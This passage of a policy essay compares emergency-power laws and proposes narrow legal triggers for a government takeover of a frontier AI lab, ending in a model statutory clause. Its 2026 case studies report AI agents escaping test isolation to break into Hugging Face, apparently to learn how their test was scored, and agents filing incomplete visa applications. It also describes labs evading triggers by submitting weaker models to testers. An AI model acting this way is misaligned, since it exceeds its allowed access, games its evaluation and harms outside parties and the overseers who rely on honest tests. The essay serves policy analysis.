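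Under the original National Emergencies Act, the two chambers of Congress could end an emergency by a resolution that did not need the president's signature. After *INS v. Chadha* (1983), such resolutions no longer had legal force, so in 1985 Congress changed the Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. When Congress voted in 2019 to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override the veto.

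Congress succeeded in 2023, when President Biden signed a resolution that ended the coronavirus emergency. He had opposed it, but he was planning to end the emergency a month later anyway. The Act also requires each chamber to consider every six months whether an emergency should end, but Congress has mostly ignored this duty.

Courts rarely decide whether a declared emergency exists or has ended. In the tariff case, the Supreme Court decided what the emergency statute allowed, not whether there was an emergency. A lab could likewise argue that an order went beyond the statute, but it would struggle to persuade a judge that a declared emergency had ended.

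A president who declares an emergency still needs a statute that allows him to seize a data centre. Once he has one, the emergency may last as long as presidents find it useful. Some members of Congress have proposed that an emergency should instead end after 30 days unless Congress approves it.

### Britain's 30-day regulations

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 already works roughly that way. It allows ministers to make emergency regulations, which can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can do, including requisition property with or without compensation. Three conditions apply:

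- An emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur.
- The regulations are necessary to prevent, control or reduce some effect of it.
- The need is urgent.

The Act defines an emergency as a situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life and the disruption of communications, health services or supplies of money, food, water or energy. An attack that shut down hospitals would qualify as an emergency, but losing a lead in AI would not.

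Emergency regulations count as necessary only if existing laws would not work, would risk serious delay, or might not be effective enough. Each regulation must also be proportionate to the problem. Ministers must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and they lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. Even with approval, they lapse 30 days after ministers made them. Ministers can make new ones, but the same conditions and votes apply. Judges can strike down regulations that violate human rights.

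| | National Emergencies Act | Civil Contingencies Act |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an emergency | The president decides | The Act defines it |
| Necessity | Not required by the Act | Required |
| Approval by the legislature | Not required | Both Houses, within seven days |
| Normal duration | One year | 30 days |
| Renewal | A notice from the president | New regulations and new votes |
| What happens if legislators do nothing | The emergency continues | The regulations lapse |

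A British minister who wanted to take over a data centre for 90 days in response to an attack would need three sets of regulations, each approved by both Houses of Parliament. If the attack was over and the ministry's own machines were working again by day 40, the minister could not honestly make the third set. An American president would need no vote during those 90 days if Congress had already granted a suitable emergency power.

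The British conditions also create a risk that the government will take too little control. If officials expect a model to become dangerous in six months, an emergency is probably not yet "about to occur", even though that may be the best time to act. Once the model has escaped, the urgency is obvious, but taking over the lab may no longer help.

No government has yet used the Act to make emergency regulations. During the coronavirus pandemic, ministers relied on public health law and a new Act that Parliament passed within days. In 2025, Parliament took one Saturday to give ministers the power to run British Steel, with no end date. Strict limits in a general emergency law do little to restrain a government that can get Parliament to pass a looser law almost as quickly.

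## Writing a narrow security trigger

The security trigger determines whether a government may take control of an AI company, and a deadline then limits how long it may keep control. Legislators could base the trigger on a fact about a model, such as its training compute, a dangerous capability or an incident it caused. They could also base it on a fact about the company, such as a refusal to supply the state, a foreign acquisition or insolvency.

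### Facts about the model

Officials can know a model's training compute before training begins. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* accepts that regulating dangerous capabilities would be more direct, but developers often discover a capability only after they have trained or even released the model. Governments therefore use compute as a proxy, usually with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The lab and its cloud company report how much compute the model uses. An auditor can check for hidden training runs by sending cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, since a chip that answers too slowly may be busy with an unreported run.

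A lab could stay under a compute threshold by training on another model's answers or by dividing the work among several models. A fixed threshold would also eventually cover many ordinary models. A 2024 paper projects that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations could be possible by 2030, which is 2,000 times the usual threshold of 10^26. Raising the threshold would exempt the ordinary models but miss more of the dangerous ones, because labs need less compute each year to train them.

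A capability demonstrated in testing is better evidence of a threat. The main civilian tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 assessments, and that developers sometimes give it versions with weaker safeguards to help it probe for security risks. Participation is voluntary, and a lab trying to evade a trigger could submit a weaker model than the one it uses internally.

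A lab could also avoid a bad result by running fewer tests. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) says AI rules should avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious labs. A takeover power that depended on a lab's own risk ratings would punish the labs that test honestly, so someone outside the lab has to measure the risk.

The frequency of testing matters too. Hastings-Woodhouse noted in 2025 that OpenAI's safety framework required new tests whenever effective compute doubled. Google DeepMind's framework required them only after a sixfold increase. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a government project set the threshold for reporting a capability well below the one for halting work. A statute could use the same gap to give officials time to inspect before they consider a takeover.

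A capability threshold becomes outdated as other developers catch up. Once anyone can download a model with the same hacking skills, taking over one lab removes little of the danger. The tester should therefore measure how much a model adds to the capabilities already available.

An incident shows that something has gone wrong in practice, but the word needs a definition. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that a lab write a "national security case" before it releases a frontier model, which is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model poses no unacceptable security risk. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in that case. If a lab has claimed that its model can't help a non-expert attack critical infrastructure, and it catches someone using the model against an electricity substation, it must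 report the event.

The definition includes near misses, as nuclear rules do. In 2024 an American nuclear operator had to notify its regulator because a plant's secondary containment had been out of action for eight hours, although nothing suggested a meltdown. The definition is also easier to apply than the OECD's, which covers events that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. An engineer on duty may not know what is plausible, but the lab has already worked out much of this in its security case. The definition should also stay current, because the lab writes a new security case for each model.

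However, the rule encourages labs to claim as little as possible. Ortega suggests that the agency review each case and insist on broad claims, for example that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The proposal also does not specify how strong the evidence must be before an event "weakens" a claim, which is tolerable for a duty to report but far too loose for a takeover.

### Facts about the company

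A refusal to supply is easy to prove, because the contracting official usually has it in writing. But an official who wants control of a lab can provoke a refusal by demanding terms the lab is sure to reject. A lab can also avoid triggering the law by accepting the order and delivering slowly. A refusal matters less once another supplier can do the same work, so a law written when there was only one good model could soon be out of date.

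Officials learn of a foreign acquisition from share registers and notices of planned deals. A buyer can stay below an ownership threshold by licensing the weights, hiring the research team or using a local company as a front. The threshold will become less useful if labs raise more of their money without selling shares, such as through long compute contracts. Officials can usually address this threat by vetoing the deal, without the state taking over the lab.

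A court can establish that a lab is insolvent, but lenders and customers can influence when that happens. A cloud company can delay a failing lab's insolvency by extending new credit, and a government that is a major customer can cause it by cancelling contracts. Insolvencies also become more common when investment falls, even if the security threat hasn't changed. The security risk is that a bankrupt lab may stop guarding its weights, or its creditors may sell them to a hostile buyer. A court order to protect the weights would be enough in most cases.

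### Four events from 2026

In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack, whose main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. In September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability under its own risk framework and limited access to the model's full hacking abilities.

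A sensible trigger would have let officials inspect OpenAI after the break-in and before Astra's release. It would not have applied to Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's contract terms in February, since the Pentagon had other suppliers. On the public evidence, it would not have applied in June to the reported jailbreak of Fable 5 either, since weaker models could find the same flaws.

| Trigger | Hugging Face break-in | Astra rated Critical | Anthropic's refusal | Fable 5 suspension |
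|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations | Fires, but for size and not for the attack | Fires, as for any model this large | Fires wrongly | Fires wrongly |
| Capability at OpenAI's Critical level | Misses it | Fires | Rightly does not fire | Rightly does not fire |
| Serious incident | Fires after the damage | Misses it, because a rating is not an event | Rightly does not fire | Fires wrongly if a jailbreak report is enough |
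| Refusal to supply | Misses it | Misses it | Fires wrongly | Rightly does not fire |
| Foreign acquisition | Misses it | Misses it | Rightly does not fire | Rightly does not fire |
| Insolvency | Misses it | Misses it | Rightly does not fire | Rightly does not fire |

Labs rarely publish their compute figures, so the table assumes that every model involved exceeded 10^26 operations. If so, the compute trigger was met all year and could not be used to distinguish a break-in from a contract dispute.

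The capability trigger's failure in July is more worrying. OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical, but its agents still attacked another company. A trigger set one level lower, at "High", would probably have covered them, but it would also have covered the new models OpenAI had been treating as High since February.

The incident trigger would have worked in July, but slowly. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Under a duty to report within 24 hours of discovery, OpenAI would therefore have given notice about a week after the attack ended.

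None of the six triggers gets all four events right. Either a dangerous capability or a serious incident is a good reason to inspect a lab. A takeover is a much bigger step, and the evidence required for it should depend on how much harm a mistake would do.

### How sure a government should be

Let p be the probability that a threat is real. Let M be the harm that a takeover would prevent if the threat is real, and W the cost of taking over a lab that posed no threat. The expected benefit of a takeover is p × M, and the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − p) × W. The government should act only if

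p × M > (1 − p) × W

which rearranges to

p > W / (W + M).

Suppose a wrongful takeover does 1 unit of harm and a justified one prevents 9. The government should act if the probability that the takeover is justified is above 1/10, or 10%. If inspectors and a security order have already removed 80% of the harm, a takeover can prevent only the remaining 1.8 units, and the threshold rises to 1/2.8, or about 36%.

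| Situation | W | M | Required probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lesser measure in place | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| A lesser measure removes 80% of the harm | 1 | 1.8 | 36% |
| As above, and the takeover prevents only half of the rest because key staff resign | 1 | 0.9 | 53% |
| A lesser measure removes 80%, and the risk of political abuse triples the cost of a mistake | 3 | 1.8 | 63% |

These numbers are all illustrative, since nobody has measured W or M for a real lab. But the calculation shows why a necessity test matters even when the threat is serious. If a lesser measure works well, a takeover adds less benefit, so the evidence for the takeover has to be stronger.

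Officials can also abuse the formula by claiming that a model could kill millions, which can make M so large that almost any suspicion is enough. If M is 999, the required probability falls to 0.1%. That may be the right threshold if the estimate is honest, but a court has little hope of checking the estimate. A statute should therefore set the required probability itself and not let officials recalculate it for each lab.

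The trigger should also require more than one kind of evidence. If 20 out of 1,000 frontier models are dangerous, a test that flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones will flag 18 dangerous models and 98 harmless ones. A flagged model would then have only about a 16% chance of being dangerous, which is above the 10% bar but well below 36%.

Now suppose half of the dangerous models also cause a serious incident, compared with 5% of the harmless ones. A model with both a flag and an incident then has about a 65% chance of being dangerous. The second piece of evidence adds less if both come from the same weakness, for example if the test flagged the model because of the incident.

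### Lesser measures and their status

Ortega's incident regime is the most complete of the recent proposals for lesser measures. A lab would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, for instance with electricity companies if an attack had brought down the grid, and then examine the model and the lab's documents to find the cause.

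Finally, the agency could issue what amount to binding security orders requiring every relevant lab to fix the weakness. Nuclear regulation offers a precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the regulator placed at least two of its own staff at every American plant.

The proposal covers only models that a lab has released to the public, so it might have missed the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test. Ortega notes that labs could in principle write security cases for internal use as well. Two bills in Congress would go further on internal use, according to Fist and colleagues. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require labs to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would cover some models that labs use only internally. Both bills will lapse unless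 Congress passes them by early January 2027.

President Trump's measures are voluntary. His executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), asks labs to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are capable enough to qualify. The order says it does not authorise compulsory licensing or permits for new models.

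The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but notes that it builds "significant institutional architecture". Officials finished the review framework by 1 August but did not publish it. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the labs had to release the results or say whether a lab had taken part. OpenAI submitted its Astra model. The review could have warned officials about Astra, but they would have needed another legal power to stop its release.

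On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI. The agreement is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company is expected to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check the controls, use an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee supervise the work (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). The accord specifically calls for companies to stop their models from hacking other systems, but it doesn't provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method.

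The companies were still setting up these arrangements in early December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed on 3 December to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and would "aim" to have the board committees meet by then.

Binding rules may follow from the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump created on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. MeriTalk (2026) reports that the task force is considering mandatory incident reports. Clayton gave the example of Anthropic agents that submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. The task force has 120 days to report, so its recommendations are due around 1 February 2027 if the count began when Trump announced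 it. The Hindustan Times reports that the recommendations will also cover the consequences of excessive regulation.

None of these federal measures yet compels a lab to report an incident or repair its security, so the 80% reduction in the example is a target rather than a description of 2026. This weakens the necessity test, because a minister with no power to issue a security order could truthfully claim that nothing short of a takeover was available. Congress should create the milder power in the same law as the takeover power or in an earlier one.

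### Capture of the trigger

A president can control when a security trigger applies if he, or someone he can dismiss, decides whether the required facts exist. The Super Intelligence Force will send its findings to Trump and his chief of staff. Its members include Pete Hegseth, who excluded Anthropic from military contracts, and one of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's risk assessment of the company. Both men may give good advice on standards, but they would be poor judges of whether Anthropic meets them.

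An agency that keeps a trigger's threshold secret can move it to suit itself. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, distinguishes a governance process, which has published thresholds and deadlines, from discretion, which depends on relationships and often on politics. She points out that export rules have long published technical limits, such as the key length of encryption software, while officials kept their assessment methods secret. The NSA could likewise publish a threshold for a model's hacking ability and keep its assessment methods secret. Because the NSA also gathers intelligence from foreign networks, it has its own use for models that find software flaws, so it is not a neutral judge of which models it should see early.

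Incumbent labs can influence the trigger before anyone uses it. Buntz reports that Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the June order on 21 May, but cancelled hours beforehand after calls from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks. They objected that that version's 90-day review would slow American labs in their competition with China. The version he signed allows 30 days. The shorter period may well be the better policy, but Musk and Zuckerberg both ran companies that develop frontier models.

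Secrecy also helps incumbents. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the framework's details. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that other companies would struggle to decide whether to take part. The accord's signatories will also meet regularly to set standards. Large labs could agree on audits that a start-up can't afford, and a later statute might make those audits the legal test of whether a lab is safe.

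### Testing the remedies

A separate fact-finder is the best protection against a president with a grudge. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware noted in *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that Anthropic had renegotiated its testing agreement with CAISI while the Pentagon was treating the company as a supply chain risk. CAISI's staff would have been better placed than the Pentagon to judge what Claude could do. But CAISI belongs to the department that suspended Fable 5, so it would need its own leadership and budget. Even then, a president who can dismiss its head may still get the finding he wants.

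A legislative vote makes more people responsible for the decision, but its value depends on who holds the majority. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the incoming Democratic majorities will investigate what AI companies have done over the past two years. They would probably examine a Trump takeover closely, whereas a Congress controlled by his own party might approve it quickly. The takeover should end automatically unless Congress approves it, because the president could veto a resolution to end it. A vote does little to limit the influence of incumbent labs, which can lobby legislators as easily as officials.

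A requirement to publish reasons works best against an agency that keeps changing its explanation. It fails if officials merely repeat the statute, as Hegseth did when he claimed that no milder measure was available. The law should require officials to identify their evidence and explain why each milder measure would fail.

A sunset clause makes officials justify state control again when it expires. Germany still renewed its Rosneft trusteeship for more than three years under a law that limited each term to six months. Each renewal should therefore require new evidence that the danger continues.

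A duty to return assets makes a takeover less attractive to anyone who wants to keep the company or pass it to a friendly owner. It works for buildings and shares but much less well for model weights, because an inspector who confirms that officials deleted the copies they declared still can't prove that no others exist.

None of these remedies controls what officials do with a model while they have it. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes several limits for a government AI project that would also suit a temporary takeover. Congress would let a board of technical experts approve or block the training of new models and any wider permissions for existing ones. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Workers could raise safety concerns anonymously through a representative, under a procedure that must resolve the dispute rather than just record it.

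These limits are more useful against a careless manager than against a president who controls the building, because the board would depend on his officials for information and enforcement.

### A model clause

A legislature could combine the most useful triggers and remedies as follows:

1. A minister may place a named model, and the equipment and work needed to contain it, under a trustee. The owners keep their title.
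2. An independent testing agency must first find a substantial likelihood that the model could cause mass casualties or shut down an essential public service. The agency must use a published standard and consider what other available models can do.
3. The agency must also find that the lab has lost control of the model or its weights, or that a serious incident has shown that its safeguards do not work.
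4. The lab must have disobeyed a binding security order, or the minister must show that no such order could work in time.
5. A refusal of contract terms, criticism of the government or insolvency is not evidence for any of these findings.
6. If serious harm is about to happen, the minister may act before the agency reports, for up to 72 hours.
7. Within two days of acting, the minister must publish reasons that describe the evidence and the lesser measures considered. A court must see any secret evidence, hear a security-cleared expert for the lab, and rule on a challenge within 14 days.
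8. Control ends after 14 days unless the legislature approves it, and after 90 days unless the agency makes new findings and the legislature votes again.
9. The trustee may only contain the danger. Officials may not use the model for other work, train a more capable one or give the weights to a competitor.
10. When control ends, the minister must return all property, delete all copied weights, let an inspector check the deletion and pay just compensation.

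The clause would not have allowed a takeover in any of the four events. OpenAI moved to contain its agents after it traced the Hugging Face attack, so the fourth condition would not have been met. Astra had a dangerous capability, but OpenAI had not lost control of it. The fifth paragraph rules out Anthropic's refusal as grounds for a takeover, and the comparison with other models would have protected Fable 5. Officials could still have inspected OpenAI and issued security orders in July and September if Congress had given them those powers.

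The phrase "substantial likelihood" is the least precise part of the clause. Requiring the danger to be more likely than not would set the threshold at 50%, which is too high if the illustrative figure of 36% is roughly right. A looser phrase gives judges room to disagree, as the two courts did over Anthropic.

The clause may also take effect too late. It requires both a dangerous capability and a failure of control, but the first failure of a very capable model could cause the harm the clause is meant to prevent. The 72-hour power helps only if officials know which lab to enter, and OpenAI needed a week to trace the July attack to its own agents. A dishonest official could also copy the weights well within those 72 hours.

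The clause also deliberately excludes supply, because a trigger that covered both danger and supply would let officials present a contract dispute as a safety emergency. If the armed forces depended on a single lab that refused to serve them, the government would have to use a rated order or ask the legislature for a separate law.

In a crisis, the ban on other government work would probably come under the most pressure. For example, a trustee might control a model that could find security flaws in every hospital's software, and the health ministry would have good reason to ask for the results. Legislators could add an exception for defensive repairs, but the same list of flaws would be just as useful to an intelligence agency planning an attack.
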